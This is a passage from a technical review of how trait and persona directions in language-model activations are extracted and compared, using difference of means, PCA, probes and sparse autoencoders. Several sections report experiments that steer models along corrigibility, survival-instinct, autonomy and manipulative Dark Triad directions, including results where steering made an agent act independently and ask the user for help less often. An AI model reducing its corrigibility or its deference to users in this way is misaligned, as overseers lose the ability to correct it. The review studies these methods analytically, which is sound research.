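| Pair differences with randomly flipped signs | δδᵀ + S |
| Activations minus the midpoint of their pair | (δδᵀ + S)/4 |
| Pair differences minus their mean | S |
| All activations pooled and centred | (δδᵀ + S)/4 + T |

With flipped signs, the differences average to roughly zero, so centring them afterwards does no harm. Without the flips, centring subtracts δ from every difference, and PCA can only return the largest source of irrelevant variation. Im and Li illustrate this with an idealised dataset in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. Difference of means recovers that vector perfectly, but the centred differences are all zero, so their first principal component is undefined. Many PCA routines centre their input automatically, so a researcher can make this mistake without noticing.

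Even the PCA variants that keep δ recover it only if it is large enough. If the main axis of irrelevant variation is perpendicular to δ and has variance s², the first component aligns with δ only when ‖δ‖² is greater than s². Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because it reduces the error in a difference of means but doesn't shrink S.

When δ is too small, two traits extracted from the same prompts can end up with the same axis. Let δ₁ = (3, 0, 1) and δ₂ = (0, 3, 1), which have an overlap of 0.1 by difference of means, and put all the irrelevant variation in the third coordinate. Uncentred PCA gives:

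| Irrelevant variance s² | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA overlap | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The traits haven't changed from one column to the next. Only the noise has, and PCA turns it into overlap.

A principal component also has no sign, so researchers have to choose its direction afterwards. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, orient each direction so that its scores correlate positively with the labels. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise aligns the signs of its five probe directions before comparing them. Using the labels to choose the sign works well for a component close to δ. If the component is nearly perpendicular to δ, its correlation with the labels is close to zero and the sign depends on sampling noise. The overlap between two such components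 may then be either 0.9 or −0.9.

### Projecting trait directions onto a few components

Some pipelines apply PCA to the finished trait directions. They stack the directions for all the traits, find the leading components and project each direction onto them. The aim is to remove noise, but the projection can also raise the overlaps.

Projecting two directions onto a single principal component is the extreme case, because their cosine can then only be 1 or −1. For two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.2, the first component of the uncentred pair lies halfway between them, so both projections point the same way and the cosine becomes 1. If the pipeline subtracts the mean direction first, the first component runs from one vector to the other, so the projections point in opposite directions and the cosine becomes −1.

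With more components the effect is weaker, but it has a definite minimum. The participation ratio of n directions that lie in k dimensions can't exceed k, and putting that limit into the ratio's formula gives

mean squared overlap ≥ (n/k − 1)/(n − 1).

For five traits, this gives a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.41 on three components and 0.61 on two, even if the original directions were perpendicular. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* uses a projection of this kind as its last step. Its published cosines don't show the effect, as the previous section explained, but any cosines computed after a projection onto three components would be subject to the 0.41 minimum.

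### How the methods compare in practice

The clearest comparison on identical activations comes from image models. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, extracted directions for 39 attributes of faces, such as smiling or wearing lipstick, and for four artefacts in photographs of skin lesions, such as rulers and hairs. For each concept they took its highest cosine with any other concept, then averaged these values. The results for one model, DINOv2, were:

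| Method | Faces | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a maximum-margin probe) | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| PCA of pooled activations | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| PCA of normalised differences | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The algebra predicts this order when concepts share noisy directions. Facial attributes often occur together. In the dataset, 99.9% of people wearing lipstick have no beard, and the same is true of people wearing heavy makeup. The difference of means for either attribute therefore includes the absence of a beard and many other features that correlate with gender. A probe can give less weight to features that vary widely both among faces with lipstick and among faces without it.

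Zaigrajew and colleagues removed each attribute's direction from images that lacked the attribute, which should ideally change nothing, and measured the effect on a classifier trained to recognise gender. The classifier's accuracy changed by an average of 15.3 percentage points with difference of means and 0.02 with the support vector machine. So the high overlaps by difference of means reflect the fact that its directions contain gender as well as the attribute.

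PCA's high overlaps are less informative. On faces, PCA gave different attributes almost the same direction, but the two directions detected their own attributes poorly. Their areas under the ROC curve were 0.68 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and the probes reached 0.88.

In language models, a probe can lie much closer to the difference of means. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes for compassion and honesty on the averaged activations of answers written by Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For both traits, the probe directions aligned closely with the differences of means at every layer. The probes were trained on only 50 scenarios for honesty and 50 prompts for compassion, which probably helps to explain the agreement, for reasons given in the last part of this section.

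Probes and difference of means can give closely aligned directions for each trait and still give quite different overlaps between traits. Suppose the cosine between the two methods' directions is 0.99 for one trait and 0.94 for another. Those are angles of 8 and 20 degrees, so switching from difference of means to probes could change the angle between the two traits by up to 28 degrees. If the difference-of-means overlap were a cosine of 0.5, the probe overlap could in principle be anything from 0.03 to 0.85. Real changes are likely to be much smaller, but showing that the methods agree on overlap requires measuring it with both.

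### Steering tests of the four methods

Im and Li compared the methods by how well their directions steer. They also support difference of means with a theorem showing that, among all fixed vectors v, it minimises the average squared distance between a trait activation and the matching contrast activation plus v. This holds for any dataset, because the mean always minimises average squared distance. It is not direct evidence about behaviour, since a vector could bring activations close together on average and still have little effect on what the model writes.

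The experiments are the better evidence. Im and Li steered Llama-7B-Chat at layer 13 on seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and wealth seeking. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. They measured the average probability that the steered model gave to that answer:

| Method | Corrigibility | Refusal | Survival instinct | Mean of seven behaviours |
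|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 86% | 88% | 62% | 71% |
| Logistic classifier | 79% | 79% | 43% | 56% |
| PCA of pair differences | 64% | 64% | 55% | 53% |
| PCA of pooled activations | 64% | 65% | 55% | 53% |

The two PCA methods score within a percentage point of each other on all seven behaviours. They may have found the same irrelevant axis, or two different axes that have equally little effect. In Im and Li's plots for corrigibility, the trait and contrast activations differ along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vectors, which supports the view that PCA found axes largely irrelevant to the behaviour. The data format may be partly responsible. The two prompts in a pair end in different answer letters, and if the letter that matches the behaviour varies between questions, the letter difference cancels in the mean but adds a great deal of variance.

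The classifier's lower scores are weaker evidence against its direction, because its vector was much shorter than the difference of means and Im and Li multiplied it by at most 3. The same plots show the two vectors pointing in similar directions. On open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated the answers, the classifier had the largest effect on three of the seven behaviours and difference of means on the other four.

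Hsu and colleagues used unit-length vectors and tuned the steering strength by grid search for each task, and the gap between difference of means and logistic regression largely closed. Over 11 tasks, the two methods averaged 69% and 66% respectively in Qwen2.5-7B, 75% and 76% in Llama-3.1-70B, and 76% and 74% in Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was large only in Llama-3.2-1B, where difference of means averaged 47% and logistic regression 55%. The tasks were things like translation and sentiment, so the result may not apply to personality, but it suggests that much of the classifier's disadvantage in Im and Li's tests came from vector length, which does not affect cosine similarity.

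### Regression and SVD directions from 406 fictional characters

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, applied two of these methods to the same Big Five data and got opposite results on how much the trait directions overlap. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. For every item, the model gave a rating on a five-point scale and a short explanation in character. They used the ratings to score each character on the five traits and the explanations to describe the character.

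Frising and Balcells then put each description in the system prompt and had the model answer ten general questions. The questions varied in how much personality they invited, from one about the primary colours, which invited hardly any, to one about a difficult decision. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last prompt token, the mean activation over the prompt and the mean activation over the answer. For each trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression to predict the score from these averages. They used the regression weights as the trait direction.

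For comparison they used singular value decomposition (SVD), which, like PCA, finds the axes of greatest variation without using the scores. At layer 18 of 80, the regression directions for different traits had low overlap, while those for the same trait from different token positions aligned reasonably well. The SVD directions for different traits tended to align with one another. They were nearly perpendicular to the regression directions at the last token, and SVD directions from different positions were also nearly perpendicular to each other. Other layers showed the same pattern.

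Frising and Balcells relate this to earlier work by Allbert and colleagues, who used a single direction to represent personality. They ask whether personality consists of several independent factors or of one common structure with small deviations. The SVD result is poor evidence for a common structure because all five traits use the same characters and ten questions. The largest axis of variation is therefore bound to be similar for each trait, whatever it represents, as in the earlier PCA example with a large s².

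The steering results support the same conclusion. In the main test, the model chose the five statements that fitted it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. Directions from regression on the prompt mean moved its choices steadily from one extreme to the other as the steering strength changed. Those from the answer mean worked less reliably, and those from the last token levelled off at about 60% and 40%. The SVD directions had no systematic effect.

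Even the successful directions had narrow effects. When the system prompt also described a character, steering no longer changed the choices, and it made little visible difference to answers to open-ended questions. Half of the ten statements also came from the questionnaire used for the trait scores. The test therefore shows that the regression directions are related to extraversion, but not that they control it in general.

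The low overlap between regression directions seems at first to contradict the difference-of-means figures of 0.3 to 0.5 in absolute size. It need not. Suppose each character's activation is the sum of two trait scores times two unit vectors, v₁ and v₂, plus noise. Let the scores be uncorrelated with variance 1, the noise have variance σ² in every direction, and the two vectors have a cosine of c. Comparing high and low scorers by difference of means returns v₁ and v₂, with an overlap of c. A regression on the first score has to avoid responding to the second, so it subtracts part of v₂:

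w₁ = v₁ − k v₂, where k = c/(1 + σ²).

The second direction, w₂, is v₂ − k v₁ for the same reason. With c = 0.5, the overlap between the regression directions is:

| Noise variance σ² | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of w₁ and w₂ | −0.50 | −0.33 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

A regression overlap near zero is therefore compatible with a difference-of-means overlap of 0.5, and we would expect this combination if noise and traits contribute about equally. The contrastive datasets in the previous section don't have this correction, because their labels cover one trait at a time and nobody fitted a probe to them.

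### Few training points in a high-dimensional space

Frising and Balcells's low overlaps have another possible cause. A sum of ten five-point ratings can take only 41 values, so each regression was probably fit to at most 41 averaged activations, each with 8,192 dimensions. With so many more weights than points, infinitely many weight vectors fit the scores exactly, and standard software returns the shortest one. Regression would fit random scores just as exactly, and two sets of random scores would produce nearly unrelated directions.

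Noise of this kind lowers an overlap by a predictable amount. Call a direction's reliability r the cosine between two estimates of it from independent samples of the same size. If the errors for two traits are unrelated, then

measured overlap ≈ true overlap × √(r₁r₂).

For a difference of means with n answers on each side, r is ‖δ‖² divided by ‖δ‖² plus 2/n times the total variance. For example, suppose a stream has 3,584 coordinates with a variance of 1 each, and two traits each have a δ of length 10 and a true overlap of 0.5. With 20 answers per side, r is 0.22 and the expected measured overlap is 0.11. The expected overlap rises to 0.37 with 200 answers per side and 0.48 with 2,000. However, if two traits use the same neutral answers as their contrast set, the error in that set's mean enters both directions, so their errors are related and noise alone would give an overlap of 0.5.

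Probes tend to be less reliable than differences of means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* extracted each direction twice, once from each half of its topics. For English text at the last token, the two versions agreed at 0.86 by difference of means and 0.52 by logistic probe in the smaller of two models, and at 0.88 and 0.68 in the larger. At the smaller model's values, a true overlap of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.43 by difference of means and 0.26 by probe. The paper used one fixed penalty for the probes and didn't choose layers to suit them, so the gap could be smaller under other settings.

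Scarce data can also have the opposite effect, keeping a probe's weights close to the difference of means, much as a large penalty would. In a very high-dimensional space, the noise in one example is nearly perpendicular to the noise in any other, provided it is spread over many dimensions. A small sample then carries almost no information about which directions are noisy, so the probe has little basis for correcting δ. This is probably why Herbster and colleagues' probes agreed so well with their differences of means.

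Which effect is stronger depends on the data. When Zaigrajew and colleagues increased the number of training images per set from 10 to 500, the overlaps between their probe directions fell. With more data, the probes could better remove what the attributes had in common, so the small samples had overstated the overlap. Part of the decline may come from measuring overlap by the highest of 38 cosines, since noise raises the maximum.

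Noise alone could reduce an overlap of 0.4 to below 0.1 only if the reliability of Frising and Balcells's directions were under 0.25, which means a cosine of less than 0.5 between each estimate and the true direction. Their tests don't rule this out. The directions separated adjectives associated with the two ends of each trait, but a direction 60 degrees off target can still separate strongly contrasting words. The alignment across token positions is better evidence of reliability, but every position used the same characters and scores, so some of the same errors would appear in each. Fitting the regressions separately on two halves of the 406 characters would measure the reliability directly. Computing differences of means between high and low scorers on the same activations would then show how much of the low overlap comes from the regression.

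## Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions of trait directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as legal language or flattery, so listing the features two traits share could in principle explain their overlap. However, there are several ways to get a list of features from contrastive data, and some can make unrelated traits look nearly identical or related traits look unrelated.

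### Three procedures

For an activation h, the encoder computes a code f(h), and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation ĥ:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec.

The function σ replaces negative values with zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. The entries of a code are therefore never negative, and most of them are zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature in the residual stream. Researchers combine these pieces in three ways, each with its own natural measure of overlap:

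| Procedure | Calculation | Overlap between two traits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding | f(v), the code of a finished trait direction v | Cosine of the two reconstructions |
| Code subtraction | Δ, the mean code of the trait texts minus the mean code of the contrast texts | Cosine of the two code differences |
| Feature selection | The features that differ most between the two sets, with their decoder columns added together | Share of common features |

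The share of common features is the number of features on both traits' lists divided by the number on either list.

### Encoding a finished trait direction

Direct encoding is the simplest procedure because it needs only the finished vector. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) identified why it fails. They studied corrigibility in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using 340 prompt pairs. The prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, only one of which stands for the corrigible answer. They computed the difference of means at the answer letter in layer 14, where steering worked best, and encoded the resulting vector with a public SAE. This SAE has 16,384 features, of which an average of 173 are active on an ordinary activation.

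For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros. Its code should be empty, but the encoder bias b_enc activates features by itself. The five strongest features for each vector were nearly the same:

| Feature | Corrigibility direction | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | Not in top five | 11.84 |
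| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The cosine between the two columns is 0.97 if the missing entries are zero and 0.99 if they are as large as possible without entering the top five. The code therefore mostly reflects the bias.

The encoder's bias dominates partly because a trait direction is much shorter than an activation. Lengthening the direction, even tenfold, doesn't solve the problem, because a difference of means also lacks the constant part that all activations share. Along feature 4888, for example, this part is strongly negative, and the encoder has a bias of about 86 to offset it. A trait direction doesn't contain this negative part, so the bias has nothing to offset.

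We can estimate the overlap between traits from Mayne and colleagues' lists of the five strongest features for each of seven behaviours, though they didn't measure it themselves. If we set every unlisted feature to zero, the 21 cosines between behaviours range from 0.93 (corrigibility and a preference for immediate reward) to 0.9999 (sycophancy and survival instinct). This suggests that unrelated traits can look nearly identical when a researcher encodes their finished directions. The reconstructions would look alike too, because they come from nearly identical codes.

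Even opposite traits would have similar codes. Reversing the corrigibility direction would lower feature 4888 only from 95.04 to 83.08, because the bias contributes 89.06 either way. Over the four features in both columns of the table, the codes for corrigibility and its reverse would have a cosine of 0.998, although the directions themselves have a cosine of −1. Codes from direct encoding have no negative entries, so the cosine between two of them can never be negative. This measure therefore could not capture the negative overlaps between neuroticism and the other Big Five traits.

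Without negative entries, the code also loses information about individual traits. Among the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts. An accurate code for the corrigibility direction would give these features negative values, but the encoder sets them to zero. The same applies to the other behaviours. Of the 100 features that differed most between positive and negative prompts, 44 to 58 had negative differences, depending on the behaviour.

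A negative value on one feature can also produce a false positive value on another. Feature 14004 fires on negative corrigibility prompts, so the trait direction points away from it. Feature 14004 has a cosine of −0.82 with feature 3517, so the trait direction also points toward 3517. Direct encoding therefore activates feature 3517, even though it rarely fires on positive or negative corrigibility prompts. Someone reading the list of active features would wrongly conclude that corrigibility involves whatever 3517 represents.

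*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the mismatch between activations and trait directions by training the SAE on steering vectors. It omits the decoder bias and doesn't centre the data, so each reconstruction is a sum of decoder columns with non-negative weights. The SAE can still represent a negative value if it learns a separate column for the opposite direction. However, the columns depend on the steering vectors in the training set, so adding traits could change the codes of the original ones.

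### Subtracting codes

Mayne and colleagues proposed code subtraction to avoid both problems. The SAE encodes only real activations, as in training, and subtracting the resulting codes can produce negative values. However, each difference now contains the errors of two reconstructions.

The algebra shows how much these errors matter. An activation equals its reconstruction plus an error e, so the difference of means δ is

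δ = W_dec Δ + (mean e over trait texts − mean e over contrast texts).

The decoder bias cancels in the subtraction. If the average reconstruction errors are the same in both sets, decoding Δ returns exactly the difference of means, so the overlap between two decoded traits is the same as without an SAE. Otherwise, the overlap can rise or fall. Suppose two traits have differences of means (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3), with an overlap of 0.31. An SAE that halves only the first coordinate, which the traits share, lowers the overlap to 0.10. If it instead halves only the other two coordinates, the overlap rises to 0.64.

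The cosine between the codes themselves is a different quantity, because it treats all features as perpendicular. The decoded overlap takes account of the angles between features. If G is the matrix of dot products between decoder columns, the dot product of two decoded traits is

Δ₁ᵀ G Δ₂,

whereas the dot product of their codes leaves out G. Features 14004 and 3517 show how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose one trait only lowers 14004 and another only raises 3517. The codes have a cosine of 0 and the traits have no features in common, but their directions in the residual stream have an overlap of 0.82. Adding the two directions to the model's activations would have much the same effect, which neither the codes nor the feature lists would reveal.

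The result also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after encoding. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, average the activations for each end of a trait, encode the two averages and subtract. Because the encoder sets negative values to zero, averaging first can erase a feature that fires rarely but strongly. For example, if a feature's value before σ is 10 on one trait text in ten and −5 on the rest, the average of the codes is 1, but the average value before σ is −3.5, so the code of the average is 0. Courtis and Hu's equations encode the two means separately, but their pipeline outline also describes decomposing the difference between the means, which would be direct encoding and would run into the bias problem.

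*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains a dictionary of 32,768 features on activations averaged over whole conversation turns, then uses contrastive prompts to find the features that correlate with a persona. The dictionary's inputs match those of the standard persona-vector pipeline, which also averages activations over the response.

### What the personality studies report

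The personality studies from 2026 use SAEs mainly to find features that steer a trait, and they report very little about overlap:

- Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, chose one feature for each of the Big Five and reported no overlaps.
- Courtis and Hu chose several features for each of the Big Five and left the dependence between traits to future work.
- Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, chose three features for the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) as a whole, so they had no separate lists to compare.
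- Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, reported cosines between five traits of AI agents, such as autonomy and persistence. Only one pair came from the same layer.

Zhang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences that described the same situation but opposite reactions to it. They kept features that fired on at least 20% of the sentences at one end of the trait and on at least 80 more sentences at that end than at the other. They then tested which of these features could steer the model's answers and chose a representative one for each trait.

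The five features they chose come from layers 9, 7, 13, 12 and 6, each with its own dictionary, so the traits cannot share features. Cosines between their decoder columns would compare directions from different layers. In a reliability check on 723 candidates, psychologists accepted 138 as able to steer their trait, or about 28 per trait. Choosing different features from these 138 could have given a different overlap. A follow-up by the same group, *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), uses the same five features and repeats the same steering scores, so it isn't an independent test.

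The steering results give some reason to doubt that the features have fully separate effects. On a benchmark of social abilities, raising extraversion, neuroticism or openness lowered the model's rule-following score from 0.56 to 0.51, 0.46 and 0.49 respectively, and the score rose when any of them was lowered. The effects are small, though. The scores are consistent with a test of about 57 questions, on which each of the three declines would be three to six answers.

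Yap's study comes closest to measuring overlap in both the SAE's latent space and the residual stream. For each trait, Yap trained a ridge regression on SAE codes from Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B to distinguish high-trait from low-trait prompts, then multiplied the weights by the decoder to get a direction in the residual stream. For risk calibration and eagerness to use tools, both at layer 21, the cosine was −0.017 between the regression weights and −0.065 between the decoded directions. All the other pairs compare different layers, which Yap notes makes their cosines hard to interpret. The largest cosine for any pair was 0.086.

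Yap's low cosines may come from the use of probes rather than from the SAE, since probe directions can have low overlap when differences of means do not, as the previous section showed. Yap didn't compute differences of means for comparison. Noise may also have lowered the cosines, because Yap had only about 300 prompt pairs per trait (1,520 for five traits) to fit up to 16,384 weights. The low values therefore don't show that an SAE separates traits better than other methods.

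The near-perpendicular directions did not have separate effects on behaviour. In Yap's tests, all five made the model act independently more often and ask the user for help less often. Part of this result comes from the scoring, because Yap measured both autonomy and deference by whether the model asked the user for help. But the autonomy direction also affected the separate tool-use score more than the autonomy score.

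No published study appears to compare SAE overlaps with difference-of-means overlaps for the same traits. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches as steering methods, as does *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), but better steering doesn't imply lower overlap. If the SAE reconstructs the relevant activations well, we would expect from the algebra that differences between SAE codes, once decoded, overlap about as much as differences of means. The cosine between the codes and the share of features they have in common could be much lower, even though the model is the same.

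### Which features make the list

Berg and Lulla's results show how much a list of features depends on the selection method. They had Llama-3.3-70B respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative persona and once as a kind one, and selected the three features that differed most. They also selected three features by searching the dictionary's labels for words such as "narcissistic". The two lists had no features in common, even though both were supposed to represent the Dark Triad.

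Steering with the features from the contrast raised the model's average score for antisocial choices in new scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale. Steering with features from the label search barely changed that score (1.33), although it raised the model's scores on a self-report questionnaire.

Even with the contrastive method, changing the texts changed most of the selected features. When Berg and Lulla repeated the selection with 15 handwritten scenarios, two of the top five features matched, so the two lists shared 2 of 8 distinct features (0.25) for the same construct in the same dictionary. A share of zero between two different traits is therefore weak evidence that they are separate, unless repeated selections for each trait overlap much more than this.

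The selection rule also matters. Suppose a feature fires on 480 of 500 extraverted sentences, with an average strength of 10 when it fires, and on 450 of 500 introverted ones, with an average strength of 2. Its mean activation differs greatly between the two sets (9.6 against 1.8), but its firing frequency differs by only 30 sentences, so Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 80 would exclude it. Features that respond to several traits may be especially likely to fire on both ends of any one trait. If so, selecting by frequency would remove the features that traits share.

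Strong statistical differences also don't guarantee that a feature affects behaviour. One of Zhang and colleagues' candidates for conscientiousness fired on 88.4% of sentences at one end of the trait and 9.6% at the other, yet steering with it barely changed the model's answers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach for steering. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe tend to steer about equally well. Several features may thus be close substitutes, and small differences in the data could determine which ones are selected.

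The lengths of the feature lists also limit the share of features they have in common. Courtis and Hu searched for the number of features that best balanced trait expression against performance on a general knowledge test, and settled on 13 for extraversion and 39 for conscientiousness. Even if all 13 extraversion features were also on the conscientiousness list, the share would be 13/39, or 0.33.

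Short lists of top features may also leave out most of a trait direction. In Yap's decoded directions, half of the squared length required between 48 and 113 features, and 95% required between 315 and 595. Two traits could share none of their top 25 features and still overlap substantially through the rest.

### Dictionary size and training seed

A larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrower ones with similar directions, which can lower the overlap between codes. Suppose agreeableness and extraversion each have a value of 3 on a "warmth" feature and 4 on a feature of their own. If the three features are perpendicular, both the codes and the decoded directions have an overlap of 9/25 = 0.36. Now suppose a larger dictionary splits warmth into "comforting" and "sociable", with a cosine of 0.9 between them, and each trait has its value of 3 on a different one. The traits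 then share no features, so the overlap between codes falls to 0, but the decoded overlap is still 0.9 × 9/25 ≈ 0.32. None of the personality studies reports how its trait overlaps change with dictionary size.

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If trait features are typical, only seven or eight out of 25 would have counterparts in an SAE trained with another seed. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, were more sensitive to the seed than SAEs that penalise the total size of the activations.

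*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that individual unstable features rarely reappear across seeds, but the subspaces they span do reappear. This suggests that the decoded overlap, which depends on the features' combined direction, should be more stable across seeds than the share of features two traits have in common. Testing this would require decoding the same traits with several dictionaries trained with different seeds.

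### Massive activations

Some of the seed dependence comes from a few extremely large values in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on ten language models. In most of these models, the first principal component accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the middle layer. A dictionary can reconstruct that component with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions. Both solutions can be equally accurate and stay within the TopK limit on active features, so which one the SAE learns depends on the seed.

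Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in a dictionary from another seed. Across the five most affected models, the average ranged from 43.5 to 48, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 features chosen at random.

Ranking features by how much they differ between trait texts is a different method, but cancelling features could distort trait overlaps there too. For example, in a plane whose first axis is the principal component, features at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) sum to (1, 0), entirely along the component. If two traits both shift activations only along this axis, their true overlap is 1. But if the cut-off keeps the first feature for one trait and the second for the other, the selected directions have an overlap of −0.5.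 Delisle and Tan didn't test trait directions, so it is unclear how often this happens.

The size of the problem varies by model. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the top 50 features were shared across seeds, so massive activations are probably not the main reason for the failure Mayne and colleagues found. The figure was 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and only 6% in Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which many papers measure persona vectors. Excluding the first token of each text reduced the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama, but the share in Qwen stayed at 99.7%.

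Massive activations also make reconstructions look more accurate than they are. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, the usual measure of accuracy, but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Traits may well lie mostly outside that component, so errors of this size could noticeably change the overlap between decoded traits.

A larger dictionary doesn't seem to help. When Delisle and Tan doubled the number of features for GPT-2, the typical dictionary still used 64 features to reconstruct the first component. In the affected models, removing the component from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstructions afterwards raised the share of top-50 features that matched across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, excluding features that point even slightly along the component from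 the ranking raised the share to 77.5–96%. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of features matched even after the component was removed, so a list of shared trait features could still change with the seed.

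## Layer and token position

A trait's direction can change completely between two layers while its overlaps with other traits stay the same. Suppose the direction for extraversion at layer 10 is (1, 0) and the direction for openness is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. If the layers in between rotate the whole space by 90 degrees, the directions at layer 20 are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their overlap is still 0.6, although each is now perpendicular to its direction at layer 10.

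Comparing one trait's direction at layer 10 with the other's at layer 20 gives a different result, which does not measure their overlap at any layer. The cosine is −0.8 between extraversion at layer 10 and openness at layer 20, and +0.8 between openness at layer 10 and extraversion at layer 20.

### How far directions and matrices change

Directions in real models rotate across layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed differences of means at the last token for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models. For each concept, Henry compared the directions at the start and end of a range of layers in which the model comes to separate that concept. The average absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.285, whereas sampling error alone would have left it at about 0.97.

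*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found similar rotation in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers built a direction for risk-taking in nine ways, for example from instructions to take risks, descriptions of thrill-seekers and the model's own choices in a gambling task. The cosine between versions of the same direction was typically about 0.5 when they were two layers apart, and was close to chance when they were eight layers apart.

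The relations between the nine directions changed less. Kocielnik and colleagues grouped the methods into families by the kind of data they used. A pair's families explained 60% of the variation in its absolute cosine, and adding depth explained only another 4.5%. But depth did matter for related directions. Among those built from personality descriptions, overlap rose by about 0.26 for every ten layers of a 28-layer model, based on a linear fit, with most of the rise in the first half. Directions that affected behaviour stayed nearly perpendicular to those that affected self-descriptions at every depth. If traits behave in the same way, a near-zero overlap at one layer is more likely to hold at other layers than a high one.

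Studies of emotions provide the most detailed comparisons of whole matrices. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotions at all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B and compared each layer's matrix with the one at layer 31. The similarity was about 0.89 over the first 22 layers, rose sharply over the next five and reached 0.999 at layers 27 to 34. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.89 between any two sampled layers in three models, using six emotions and written stories. The matrix changed more with images than with stories.

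Both studies measure similarity by the cosine between the entries of two matrices, so halving every overlap would not lower the score. Hollowell's other results suggest that the size of the overlaps does change between layers. The first principal component of the emotion directions carries 43% of their variance at layer 10 and 27% at layer 31. For directions of equal length, that component alone contributes a root-mean-square overlap of 0.43 at layer 10 and 0.27 at layer 31.

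The cosine between two matrices can also be high when their patterns differ, because it does not subtract the mean. For example, the lists (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.8 even though their order is reversed. Hollowell checked for this problem with Pearson correlations, which do subtract the mean, and got practically the same values. The problem is a greater concern with six emotions, which give only 15 cosines to compare.

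### A sharp turn at one attention layer

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared persona directions across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used difference of means over the whole response for six traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning defeatist. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Izawa and colleagues extracted the direction before and after each part and plotted heatmaps of the cosine between the directions at every two of these points.

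For all six traits, the directions drifted gradually through the early layers, turned sharply when the attention part of one layer added its output (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and stayed nearly constant to the end of the model. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an early blog post on Llama 2 7B, reported a similar pattern, in which directions for behaviours such as sycophancy changed more smoothly after about layer 11.

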